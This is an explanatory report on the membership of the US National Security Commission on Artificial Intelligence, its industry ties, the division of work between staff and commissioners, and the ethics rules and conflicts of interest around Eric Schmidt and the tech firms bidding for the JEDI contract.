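# Who served on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and how its membership shaped its work

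## The fifteen commissioners and how they were chosen

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised Congress and the President on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security from 2018 to 2021. Its fifteen members, called commissioners, kept their ordinary jobs while they served, and a staff drafted its reports. Its main product was a 756-page final report. Four commissioners held senior jobs at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google for a decade. Critics have therefore treated the commission's advice as coming partly from an industry with a stake in it. How fair that is depends first on who the members were and who picked them.

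### What Congress asked for

Congress created the commission in Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. President Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018, at Fort Drum, New York, in the district of Republican Representative Elise Stefanik. The American Institute of Physics described her as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

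The law told the commission to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its "national security and defense needs". It then listed ten subjects, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that sued the commission over its secrecy, quoted in full in EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019):

- American competitiveness in AI, including public-private partnerships and investment
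- ways to keep a technological advantage
- international cooperation and competition, including foreign investment
- support for basic and advanced research
- education and recruitment of a skilled workforce
- the risks of military AI, including the law of armed conflict and the danger of escalation
- ethics
- data standards and the sharing of training data
- ways to manage the technology as it changes
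- anything else that the commission thought relevant to the common defense

Most of these subjects rest on the assumption that the United States should develop more AI and stay ahead of other countries. Military risk and ethics are the clearest exceptions. Congress had therefore set a general direction for the commission before any commissioners were appointed.

The law allowed the commission at most $10 million from the Pentagon's budget and set a tight timetable, with a first report due within 180 days and the commission closing on October 1, 2020. The commissioners first met on March 11, 2019, a month after the deadline for that first report, and delivered a four-page version on July 31. Congress then used the next year's defense act to extend the commission by a year and set March 2021 as the date for the final report, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum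 Opinion* (2020) recounts. The commissioners met that deadline, approving the report unanimously and submitting it on March 1, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The commission dissolved on October 1, 2021, as Leishman had reported it would in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (2021).

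### Who filled the seats

Under Section 1051, the Secretary of Defense chose two commissioners and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. The other twelve seats belonged to six congressional committees: the armed services and intelligence committees of each chamber, the Senate commerce committee and the House energy and commerce committee. Each committee's chair picked one commissioner, and so did its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Commissioners served for the life of the commission and counted as federal employees.

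The law reserved no seat for any profession or interest group, and it made nobody responsible for balancing the membership. Fourteen officials chose the fifteen commissioners, mostly one each. Half of the twelve congressional appointees worked for an organization in their nominator's own state. John Thune of South Dakota chose the president of Dakota State University, and Bill Nelson of Florida chose the head of a research institute in Pensacola. Adam Smith of Washington chose a Microsoft scientist, and Mark Warner of Virginia chose the head of an investment fund there. The two Californians, Devin Nunes and Adam Schiff, chose an Oracle executive and a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. This doesn't prove that geography decided any of the choices, since all six were plausible candidates on other grounds, but it is what one would expect if each legislator looked for a good person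 he already knew of and left the overall mix to chance.

Warner first named Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve, Inside Defense reported. Warner withdrew the nomination and appointed Chris Darby of In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies.

The legal deadline for appointments was November 13, 2018, according to Inside Defense. The House Armed Services Committee's two picks, Schmidt and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, became public a day later (Bertuca, 2018, *Thornberry and Smith name new AI commissioners*). The full list followed on January 18, 2019. By then Democrats had won control of the House and Nelson had lost his Senate seat, but neither change affected the appointments.

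The table gives each commissioner's job at about the time of appointment. The nominators come from the list that NSCAI published with its final report. That list names only the committee for Ken Ford, so Nelson's name comes from Inside Defense. Posts marked 2021 come from the biographies in NSCAI's *Appendix F*; where a later post is certain, the table shows that one.

| Commissioner | Job at appointment | Nominator | Nominator's party | Latest confirmed post |
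|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company; chair of the Defense Innovation Board | Mac Thornberry, chair, House Armed Services | Republican | Founder of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private think tank (October 2021) |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Senior fellow, Center for a New American Security | Jack Reed, ranking member, Senate Armed Services | Democrat | Owner of TeamWork LLC, a defense consultancy (2021) |
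| Safra Catz | Co-chief executive, Oracle | Devin Nunes, chair, House Intelligence | Republican | Appointed to the President's science council (2026) |
| Steve Chien | Head of the AI group, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff, ranking member, House Intelligence | Democrat | Same post (2021) |
| Mignon Clyburn | Fellow, Open Society Foundation | Frank Pallone, ranking member, House Energy and Commerce | Democrat | Principal, MLC Strategies (2021) |
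| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner, vice chair, Senate Intelligence | Democrat | Same post (2021) |
| Ken Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Bill Nelson, ranking member, Senate Commerce | Democrat | Same post (2021) |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | John Thune, chair, Senate Commerce | Republican | Same post (2021) |
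| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Adam Smith, ranking member, House Armed Services | Democrat | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft (2021) |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden, chair, House Energy and Commerce | Republican | Became chief executive of Amazon (July 2021) |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners | Wilbur Ross, Secretary of Commerce | Trump administration | Same post (2021) |
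| William Mark | Head of information and computing sciences, SRI International | James Mattis, Secretary of Defense | Trump administration | Same post (2021) |
| Jason Matheny | Former director, Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity | Richard Burr, chair, Senate Intelligence | Republican | Became president of RAND, a research organization (2022) |
| Katharina McFarland | Consultant, Cypress International | Jim Inhofe, chair, Senate Armed Services | Republican | Chair, Board on Army Research and Development, National Academies (2021) |
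| Andrew Moore | Dean of computer science, Carnegie Mellon, until December 2018; then head of Google Cloud AI | James Mattis, Secretary of Defense | Trump administration | Head of Google Cloud AI (2021) |

### Backgrounds

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and then executive chairman, first of Google and later of Alphabet, until 2017. When Thornberry appointed him, he was chairing the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advised the Pentagon on technology. The vice chair, Robert Work, spent 27 years in the Marine Corps and was deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-highest post, from 2014 to 2017. In that post he promoted the "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to use new technology to restore the American advantage over rival militaries. He brought the same concern to the commission. In talking points that NSCAI prepared after its first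 meeting, Work describes China as "all-in" on AI and argues that the United States must "grasp the inevitability of AI".

Two commissioners, Gilman Louie and Darby, had led In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture investor that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up in 1999. It puts money into young companies whose products the intelligence agencies might use. Louie was its first chief executive and stayed until 2006; Darby took over in September of that year and still ran it when the commission reported. Before In-Q-Tel, Louie worked in video games, where he designed a flight simulator of the F-16 fighter and licensed Tetris from its developers. By 2019 he was a private venture capitalist who held many board seats and sat on technical advisory boards at Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Darby had run several technology companies before In-Q-Tel, including an internet security firm.

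Jason Matheny's career was unlike any other commissioner's. He had worked on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He later directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, and co-chaired the task force that wrote the federal government's 2016 plan for AI research. In early 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The draft biography that the commission's staff compiled in December 2018 mentions his work on existential risks, but the version printed in the 2021 final report mentions only that he "worked at Oxford University". The cut may mean little, but someone who read only the final report would not learn that a commissioner had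 worked on existential risks.

Horvitz, a Microsoft employee, had the longest record of work on the social effects of AI and was the commissioner best placed to advise on ethics. He is a physician and computer scientist, and a former president of the main American scientific society for AI. He founded the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-running review of AI's effects on society, and co-founded the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and nonprofits together on ethical questions.

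Katharina McFarland spent over thirty years in government and knew Pentagon purchasing from serving as assistant secretary of defense for acquisition from 2012 to 2017. Mignon Clyburn had spent almost nine years on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet services. She had worked there to get rural, Native and poor communities connected, and was the only commissioner whose main public record concerned the people affected by technology policy.

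### How many came from industry

Four commissioners worked for large technology companies when the commission began its meetings: Catz at Oracle, Horvitz at Microsoft, Jassy at Amazon and Moore at Google. This is the narrowest sensible count, though Moore was still dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University when the Pentagon notified the Senate of his appointment in November 2018. Google had announced in September that he was returning to the company, so Mattis presumably knew about the move.

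Schmidt is harder to classify because he had given up his executive roles but remained a technical adviser to Alphabet. For this reason, C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* described Google as "functionally represented twice". If Louie's seat on Google's advisory board also counts, the company had some tie to three of the fifteen commissioners.

Adding Schmidt and the two investors, Louie and Darby, brings the total to seven. Darby is the doubtful case. He chose and funded companies, as any venture capitalist does, but In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit that serves government agencies. He counts if "industry" means a professional stake in moving commercial technology into government, but the total falls to six if it means private profit.

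Counting board seats and consultancies in the defense business adds two more members, McFarland and Work, for a total of nine. McFarland was a consultant at Cypress International, a firm that advises defense companies, when Inhofe chose her. By 2021 she was also a director of SAIC, a large government contractor, and an adviser to Raytheon's missile division. Work had joined Raytheon's board in 2017, soon after he left the Pentagon, but his two commission biographies omit the board seat and list only his own consultancy. Louie would also count, through Lockheed Martin and the satellite company Maxar, but he is already in the total.

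William Mark is just outside all three counts but arguably should be included. His employer, SRI International, is a nonprofit research institute, but his division licensed its technology to corporations and created companies, including Siri, whose voice assistant Apple bought. Including him would raise the figure to ten. Chien's draft biography mentions consulting for "several multinational corporations" but doesn't name them, which seems too little evidence to reclassify him. The remaining four, Clyburn, Ford, Griffiths and Matheny, came from public service, universities or nonprofit research.

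So the count runs from four to nine, with eight needed for a majority. In *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* (2019), EPIC wrote that representatives of large technology firms "dominate" the commission. This is numerically wrong, because employees of such firms held about a quarter of the seats, or a third with Schmidt. The broader charge, that most commissioners had a professional tie to companies that sell technology or weapons, is correct, but it depends on the defense contractors as much as on Silicon Valley. The interviewer Justin Hendrix was more accurate when he described the commission to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman as "the Military-Industrial Complex plus big tech" in Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*.

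### Who had no seat

No commissioner came from a civil liberties, privacy or human rights organization. C4ISRNET treated Clyburn as the representative of civil society because of her fellowship at the Open Society Foundation, a philanthropy that funds human rights work, but a fellowship is weak grounds for representing a whole sector, and her career had been in regulation. No commissioner came from a labor union either, though the commission's legal mandate included the workforce. None of the fifteen biographies describes a career in the law of armed conflict, which Section 1051 lists among the commission's subjects.

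EPIC pressed this point to the end. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021), its senior counsel, John Davisson, accepted that private industry deserved a voice. But he argued that the commission also needed members who would argue for strong limits on the use of AI, because its recommendations went well beyond what the Pentagon should buy and touched rules for AI that would affect everyone. EPIC had its own quarrel with the commission and is the kind of group that would have expected a seat, but the gap Davisson described is plain from the membership list.

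NSCAI wrote in its *Final Report* that it had consulted civil society. Consultation has some value, but the people a commission consults do not vote on its report and cannot refuse to sign it.

In January 2021, while the commission was still at work, Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a standing panel on AI policy in general, under different rules. The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, has the Secretary of Commerce alone appoint the members and requires that they represent a range of perspectives, including those of "civil rights and disability rights organizations". Section 1051 had no such requirement. A defense bill created the NSCAI, and the legislators who filled most of its seats sat on committees for the armed services, intelligence and commerce. They would have needed to make a deliberate effort to choose a civil liberties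 lawyer, and none of them chose one.

### Party balance

Two days after the first meeting, The Washington Times (2019) reported that the new commission "is being led by Democrats". The article based this claim on three people. Schmidt had been a major donor and informal adviser to President Obama, Work had been Obama's deputy secretary of defense, and Ylli Bajraktari, then a new staff member, had worked on Obama's National Security Council.

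The newspaper's description is fair enough for the top of the commission, but Democrats did not control the membership. Republicans and Democrats in Congress appointed six commissioners each, and members of Trump's cabinet appointed the other three, so Republican legislators and a Republican administration chose nine of the fifteen. Thornberry, a Republican, appointed Schmidt, the newspaper's main example.

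However, the even party split among congressional appointments is weaker evidence of balance than it looks, because the law guaranteed it by giving one pick to the chair and one to the ranking member of each committee. The result would have been six to six whomever they chose. A nominator's party is also a poor guide to the nominee's. Inhofe, a conservative Republican, chose McFarland, who had held senior Pentagon posts under Obama. Nelson, a Democrat, chose Ford, whom George W. Bush had once nominated to the board of the National Science Foundation. Some commissioners' politics are not on record, and the unanimous vote on the final report gives no sign that they split along party lines.

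Party mattered a little for the industry seats. Four commissioners came from large technology companies. Republican chairs picked Catz and Jassy, whose employers were then fighting in court over a Pentagon cloud contract. Trump's defense secretary picked Moore, and a Democrat picked Horvitz. Counting Schmidt, the Republican side chose four of the five.

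## How commissioners and staff divided the work

A full-time staff under the executive director, Yll Bajraktari (also spelled Ylli), did most of the commission's research and writing. The best evidence of how this worked is a set of emails, agendas and minutes that EPIC obtained by suing. These records cover 2019 much better than the later years.

### From briefing to vote

The commissioners settled their procedure at the first plenary, on March 11, 2019, according to the summary in NSCAI's *Orientation* (2020). The whole commission would meet for a full day every other month, and working groups would meet monthly in between. Each group would have three commissioners, two permanent staff members and an outside expert. Commissioners could attend any group's meetings and could send stand-ins, who could not vote. Schmidt and Work told their colleagues that the commission had to do more than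 "describe, complain, and report" and should aim at legislation and policy.

Plenaries turned out to be rarer than planned. EPIC lists five closed ones between March 2019 and January 2020, on average eleven weeks apart.

The workforce group's recommendations are the easiest to trace from start to finish. In April 2019 the staff wrote a discussion paper on how the military teaches AI and promotes people who understand it. Under planning papers released by NSCAI, the staff would find and invite experts to brief the group, and its chair, Griffiths, would approve each one. The June 7 agenda scheduled a full day of speakers from the National Security Agency, Google, Amazon and elsewhere. By September 9 the group had draft recommendations to discuss. The commissioners agreed, for example, that the government was unlikely to match private pay and should compete through scholarships and the appeal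 of public service. The staff were then to revise their research memo to reflect the commissioners' comments, according to the minutes in NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research*.

NSCAI released a schedule that called for draft workforce recommendations in early 2020 and final ones that summer. In the last stage, "champion activation", supporters would promote the results. The commission sent Congress a set of recommendations for the first quarter of 2020, and the House put 11 provisions based on them into its defense bill, less than eighteen months after a staff paper on the AI workforce. Most of the provisions came from the commission's workforce proposals, Representative James Langevin said at the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021).

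From July 2020 the commission voted in public, because a court had ordered it to open its meetings. At the first public meeting, on July 20, the commissioners unanimously approved all 35 recommendations for the second quarter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). They approved 71 draft recommendations at another meeting, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Approves 71 Recommendations to Boost U.S. AI Strategy*. The vote on the final report was also unanimous.

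Unanimity at the end of such a process is little evidence of how much the commissioners disagreed during it. They disagreed in public at least once, in the autumn of 2020, over how the country should respond to malign uses of AI. McFarland objected that nobody had clearly defined "malign AI", and Moore doubted that anyone could prepare for the next attacks. The commissioners voted to take the subject out of their third-quarter report and return to it later, according to Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020). If they regularly postponed contested items like this instead of splitting over them, that would explain the unanimous votes.

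### From five groups to six lines of effort

The commission reorganized its subjects twice. The table matches the groups it first proposed with what replaced them. The matches for 2020 are partly inferred from the titles. MeriTalk counted six "lines of effort", the commission's later term for working groups, but named only five. The sixth was probably ethics, which Langevin called a line of effort at the September 2020 hearing.

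| Proposed in March 2019 | Adopted in May 2019 | Line of effort in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Working group | Strengthening the Triangular Alliance for AI Research and Development |
| National security applications | Working group, with lethal autonomous weapons added | Applying AI for National Security Missions |
| AI for citizens and the economy | Special project on public-private partnerships | None of its own |
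| Preparing citizens and the workforce | Working group on the national security workforce | Training and Recruiting AI Talent |
| International competitiveness and cooperation | Working group | Protecting and Building Upon U.S. Technology Advantages; Marshalling Global AI Cooperation |
| No group | Special project on responsible use, including ethics | Ethics |
| No group | Special project on data | None of its own |

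Both groups meant for the general public shrank. Slides released by NSCAI (2020) list energy, farming, corporate use of AI and "overcoming privacy concerns" among the subjects of the group on citizens and the economy. When the group met in Santa Clara on May 7, with Clyburn as chair, the subject was how the Pentagon could work better with Silicon Valley. The speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Trae Stephens, chairman of the weapons start-up Anduril. Two weeks later, according to NSCAI's *Plenary Session #2, May 20, 2019* (2020), the commissioners settled on four working groups, dropping this one and leaving its subject to a special project. The group on preparing citizens narrowed its focus to government workers, though it planned to turn to the wider workforce later. The narrowing is defensible, since Congress had asked for advice on national security, but it meant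 that by the summer of 2019 no group had the public as its main concern.

The first proposal had no group for ethics. Ethics then became a special project for which commissioners volunteered, and by September 2020 it was a line of effort that included Clyburn and Griffiths.

### Who came to the meetings

The released papers list the commissioners at five working group meetings in 2019, though the names for the meeting on public-private partnerships come from an agenda rather than minutes.

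| Date | Subject | Chair | Other commissioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 7 | International competition | Matheny | Darby, Louie |
| May 7 | Public-private partnerships | Clyburn | Chien; a stand-in for Jassy |
| June 28 | Research | Moore | Schmidt, Horvitz (remotely) |
| September 9 | National security applications | Catz | McFarland, Chien, Jassy (by video) |
| September 9 | Workforce | Griffiths | Mark, Clyburn |

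Thirteen of the fifteen commissioners appear once each in the four sets of minutes. The exceptions are Ford and Work, who was scheduled to brief the applications group that September morning on his own Third Offset Strategy. If each group still had three members, all of them attended. But these meetings are a small sample of the dozens the commission held in its first year. NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020), which covers one batch of records, lists agendas but no minutes for the applications group on April 26 and the international group on June 20.

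Commissioners with industry ties were most concentrated in the research group, where all three had links to Google or Microsoft. The applications group included both Catz and Jassy.

But the technology executives were also the hardest members to bring together in person. Twelve commissioners attended the first plenary. Catz, Horvitz and Jassy were absent, so Moore was the only one there of the four who worked for large technology companies. Jassy then sent a stand-in on May 7 and joined by video on September 9, so none of these attendance lists shows him there in person. Schmidt expected to miss the morning of the May 20 plenary in San Jose and offered to phone in. In an email released by NSCAI (2021), apparently from the same weekend, he told the staff that his airplane was broken. These absences made the commission more dependent on the people who were there every day, but they don't prove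 a lack of influence, since a chair can do a great deal by phone.

### What the executive director controlled

Bajraktari joined the Pentagon in 2010 and served under Work, the commission's future vice chair, when Work was deputy secretary of defense. He then moved to the National Security Council, where he became chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, one of President Trump's national security advisers. He had therefore worked under presidents of both parties before the commission began.

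On April 22, 2019, six weeks after the first plenary, Bajraktari emailed Schmidt and Work to ask for authority to seek more time from Congress (NSCAI, 2020). He wanted to move the commission's end from October 2020 to March 2021. He wrote that the commission had started late and that the extra months would let it present a nearly finished report to the incoming administration. Schmidt replied about ten minutes later, "Completely agree". Work wrote that he had already discussed the request with Bajraktari and supported it.

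Bajraktari also planned to tell the other thirteen commissioners that an extension would not automatically lengthen their own terms. He intended to explain the request to them, not ask their permission. Congress later granted more time. The decision to seek an extension concerned timing rather than policy, but it moved the report to after a presidential election, and on the visible evidence three people made it in an hour. Work and Schmidt exchanged further messages that morning, but the commission blacked out everything except Work's question, "Am I missing something?"

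Bajraktari spent much of his time on Congress. Two days after the extension request, he met an aide to Senate majority leader Mitch McConnell whom he described as "an old friend". The aide offered to gather 70 to 100 Senate policy staffers for a briefing on AI. Over the next month, Bajraktari met aides to the other three party leaders in Congress. After the briefing, on June 28, he drafted a thank-you letter in the names of Schmidt and Work, and Schmidt added one line at the top and sent it. At the 2020 hearing, Stefanik thanked Bajraktari by name for his "incredible work".

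Schmidt had his own direct access to Congress. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, sent him the outline of a bill to spend $100 billion on technology research over five years and signed the message "Your friend". Schmidt later asked the staff whether there was a written response he could send back.

Schmidt and Bajraktari shared the work of hiring. Bajraktari recruited Tara Rigler to run communications, and Schmidt wrote to encourage her to accept. When Schmidt recommended a Stanford undergraduate for a summer job with either the commission or the Defense Innovation Board, Bajraktari replied that he was "happy to accommodate".

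### The staff

NSCAI's *Staff List* names 44 staff members, 23 interns and 59 outside contributors. Of the staff, 29 worked in research and analysis, and the other 15 were executives, senior advisers and people in legislative affairs, operations and law. The commission had about two researchers for every part-time commissioner. The March 2019 plan called for only ten permanent staff members, two for each of five groups. The published list probably includes everyone who served at any point, so fewer than 29 researchers may have worked there at one time.

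Some of the staff were detailees, on loan from other agencies. Bajraktari thanks departments in *Letter from the Executive Director* for lending both civilians and military personnel, but the staff list does not identify them. Three researchers are listed as an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. Michael Gable signed an email on March 1, 2019 as an official of the Pentagon's research office and another a week later as the commission's chief of staff. Detailees normally return to the agency that lent them, so some of the people who drafted advice for the Pentagon could expect to work there again. That is a tie to the subject, as a seat on a company's board is, but it gets much less attention.

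The outside contributors include several people who had briefed the commissioners. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran the Pentagon's AI center when he spoke at the first plenary. Christopher Kirchhoff of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, spoke at the same meeting about what makes commissions succeed. Another contributor was Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI whose newsletter Schmidt had forwarded to Work and Bajraktari. The list doesn't describe what each contributor did, so it can't show how much any of them affected the report.

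### Who had more say over the text

The staff wrote the reports. Under a job description in NSCAI's *Position Designation Record* (2020), researchers "write sections of the final and any interim Commission reports" and pass their analysis to dedicated writers. Schmidt told Rigler how much the commissioners "rely on the staff to research, develop, and recommend actions for us to review". He was trying to recruit her and had reason to flatter the staff, but the minutes describe the same arrangement. On September 9, 2019, the applications group left the staff to turn its research memo into part of the interim report, circulate a draft by September 27 and arrange a call for comments the following week. With other demands on their time and only a few days to read the draft, the commissioners probably corrected it more than they rewrote it.

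Commissioners had more say over subjects and conclusions. They chaired the groups, approved speakers and told the staff which recommendations to pursue. Nothing could go out in the commission's name without their votes. Some commissioners also did detailed work. McFarland, for example, was to develop the proposals on military purchasing with the staff. Stefanik credited the commissioners with "hundreds of hours" of service.

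Most likely, the staff had more say over wording and evidence, while the commissioners decided what the reports covered and what they would not sign. The available records can't confirm this, because the commission withheld most of the papers that would show how drafts changed, citing the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exemption for internal deliberation. An earlier index, also titled NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020), shows that it withheld a 46-page staff memo on international cooperation on those grounds. One released exchange concerns a footnote in the interim report that criticized the European Union's data protection law, but the commission removed the names, so it is impossible to tell whether a commissioner or a staff member was arguing for the footnote.

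Even the minutes are partly the staff's version of events. To justify cutting parts of the June 28 minutes, the commission described them as the staff's "impressions, takeaways, and next steps". A staff member chose the wording of any line beginning "Commissioners agreed", though the line may still be accurate.

### After October 2021

Schmidt announced his think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), four days after the commission dissolved. SCSP is a subsidiary of the Schmidt family's private foundation. Schmidt became its chair, and its board came to include Work; Mac Thornberry, who had appointed Schmidt to the commission; and Nadia Schadlow, one of the commission's outside contributors.

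Much of the commission's staff moved to SCSP. Bajraktari became its chief executive and Gable its executive vice president. Angela Ponmakha, the commission's director of operations, became a vice president and later chief of staff. At least one intern, Ariana Orne, also joined. By 2023 SCSP had about 30 full-time employees.

The move means that many of the people who know best how the final report was produced have since worked for the commission's former chair, which makes their accounts of his influence over it harder to rely on. It doesn't show that the staff wrote the report to please a future employer, and no released email from 2019 mentions such a plan.

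SCSP continued the commission's work on competition with China and extended it to other technologies. In 2023 it held an event at Griffiths's university in South Dakota and ran war games with RAND, where Matheny was president, to simulate a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In March 2025 it urged the new Trump administration to adopt a national robotics strategy. The next month it co-hosted a summit on AI and biotechnology with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

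## Financial interests, ethics rules and closed meetings

Commissioners kept their jobs, shares and board seats while advising the government on a technology that many of them sold or invested in. Federal law allows this for special government employees, who work for the government for a limited number of days. The conditions it places on them are narrower than most people would expect, and the public can check very little of how the commission applied them.

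### What the rules forbade

The central rule, Section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars officials from taking part in "particular matters" in which they have a financial interest. The Code of Federal Regulations (1996) states that the ban covers independent agencies and special government employees, so it covered the commissioners.

*Keeping Committees Clear of Ethical Problems*, a 2004 guide from the DoD Standards of Conduct Office for officials who run the department's advisory committees, explains the rules on financial conflicts of interest. The guide may not have governed the commission directly, since it was an independent body funded by the Pentagon, but the same criminal statute applied. Under that statute, the financial interests of a member's spouse, minor children and employer count as the member's own, so Andy Jassy could not have advised on a matter affecting Amazon even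 if he had owned no Amazon shares. Giving advice counts as taking part in a matter, and a member who never meant to profit can still be prosecuted. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

Whether a member has a conflict then depends almost entirely on what counts as a "particular matter". Contracts and legal disputes count, as do policies that focus on a small, identifiable group of companies. The guide's example is a committee that recommends buying more drones when only two or three companies make them. But the guide says that Pentagon committees generally deal with "broad policy matters, not particular matters", which greatly reduces the potential for conflicts.

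A commissioner from a technology company could legally vote to double federal spending on AI research, because the increase would help many others besides his employer. He might break the law by voting to buy more of something that only his employer and two rivals sold. Large-scale cloud computing for the military is harder to classify, since few American companies can supply it.

Under the guide, members must disclose their finances before their first meeting, on either a public or a confidential form, and sign a statement disqualifying themselves from matters that affect their holdings. The official who manages the committee compares each member's holdings with the agenda before every meeting. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office says its ability to spot conflicts is "very limited" because it doesn't know what the committees discuss. If the commission followed the same practice, the commissioners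 were screened mainly by staff who worked for them.

A member with a conflict normally recuses themselves by leaving the room, and the minutes should record the absence. Alternatively, the official who appointed the member can grant a waiver. The guide says that waivers generally can't cover a member's job but can cover shares worth less than 5% of the member's portfolio, which for a billionaire could be a very large holding. Federal rules provide a separate waiver for members of advisory committees, but until June 2020 the government denied that the commission was one, so it would have had trouble using that waiver.

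It is not clear whether any commissioners recused themselves or received waivers. EPIC's accounts of the commission mention neither. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Pentagon about both in 2022, but her letter doesn't name a case. These omissions are weak evidence that there were none, because recusals would appear in minutes that the commission released only in part.

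A later dispute shows how narrowly the Pentagon can read the rule. In 2023 Warren challenged its use of two special government employees who also worked for a defense consultancy and an investment firm. The Pentagon replied that they did only research and internal policy work, took no part in matters affecting outside companies' finances and therefore needed no waivers. Warren (2023) answered that people who help write the criteria for government investment also influence which companies qualify. The two worked in a different office, but the same disagreement applies to the commission, whose whole job was to recommend policy.

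### The employers and the Pentagon's cloud

Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. For most of the commission's existence, the Pentagon was trying to award the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which would have paid one company up to $10 billion over ten years.

| Date | Cloud contract | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Pentagon invites bids for JEDI | Congress creates the commission a month later |
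| October 2018 | Google drops out of the bidding | Appointments are under way |
| December 2018 | Oracle sues over the terms | The full list of members follows in January |
| April 2019 | The Pentagon narrows the field to Amazon and Microsoft | Working groups are meeting |
| October 25, 2019 | The Pentagon chooses Microsoft | The fourth plenary was the day before |
| November 2019 | Amazon sues | The interim report comes out |
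| July 6, 2021 | The Pentagon cancels JEDI | The final report is four months old |
| December 7, 2022 | A successor contract worth up to $9 billion goes to all four companies | The commission closed 14 months earlier |

Section 208 would have kept Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jassy out of any discussion of who should win JEDI. Their employers also wanted different results. Catz and Jassy served in the same working group while their companies competed for the contract, and both companies sued over it. It's hard to see how the commission could have favored one company without the others noticing.

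The companies shared an interest in the Pentagon buying more commercial cloud computing and AI, whichever company sold it. The successor contract served that interest for all four, though this doesn't show that the commission had any part in its design. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, made the broader charge in *Playing Both Sides* (2022) that Google, Oracle and Amazon "stand to profit from the recommendations the Commission made". That is very likely true, but it would be true of most companies that sell AI, which is why the criminal statute does so little about it.

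### Schmidt's investments

Eric Schmidt's financial interests were much harder to identify than those of an ordinary executive. Records the commission released to EPIC in November 2020 showed that he had filed a 38-page financial disclosure form. The commission withheld the entire form, presumably because it was the confidential kind. Winters calls it "far longer" than the other commissioners' forms. Its length shows that Schmidt had many holdings, but not which of them the commission's work could affect.

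EPIC found a partial answer in other sources. Winters lists Schmidt's 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw and his investments in Abacus.AI; Sandbox AQ, which Google's parent company spun off; and Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military. The list dates from 2022 and doesn't include purchase dates, so it may not match what he owned as chair.

In October 2022 CNBC counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and entities connected to him. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites a later count of "at least 57" from another outlet's report. That figure includes investments by funds in which Schmidt only had a stake, so he may not have chosen, or even known about, all of them.

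CNBC's main example was Beacon, a company that uses AI to help businesses manage freight. Schmidt invested in it personally and disclosed the investment to the government, but the public learned of its connection to his advisory work only from the press. His representative said he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any.

Beacon is also a weak example of a conflict of interest. A freight company might gain a little from a national push for AI, but it's hard to think of a commission recommendation that would have benefited it in particular.

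The companies that sold to the military are a better test of conflicts of interest. On December 13, 2022, Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin about two of them, drawing on reporting by the technology news site Protocol (Warren 2022). Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt's venture capital firm, had invested in both. The Air Force had made Rebellion Defense eligible for up to $950 million in contracts for a battle management system, though that was a maximum and not what the company earned. Duality Technologies won contracts from the Pentagon's advanced research agency while Schmidt chaired the commission.

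Warren called this a "clear conflict of interest", because the commission's recommendations could send money to Schmidt and his business partners, who had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. She was right in the everyday sense of the phrase, since he was urging the government to spend more in a field where he was a large investor. It was a conflict under Section 208 only if he advised on something specific enough to affect those companies directly, and her letter doesn't identify such advice.

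She also brought up a 2019 ProPublica report that Google had won a $17 million Pentagon subcontract for image recognition a year after Schmidt joined the Defense Innovation Board, where he could learn how the department used such services. The report concerned a different advisory body, but it meant the Pentagon had some warning before the questions about the commission arose.

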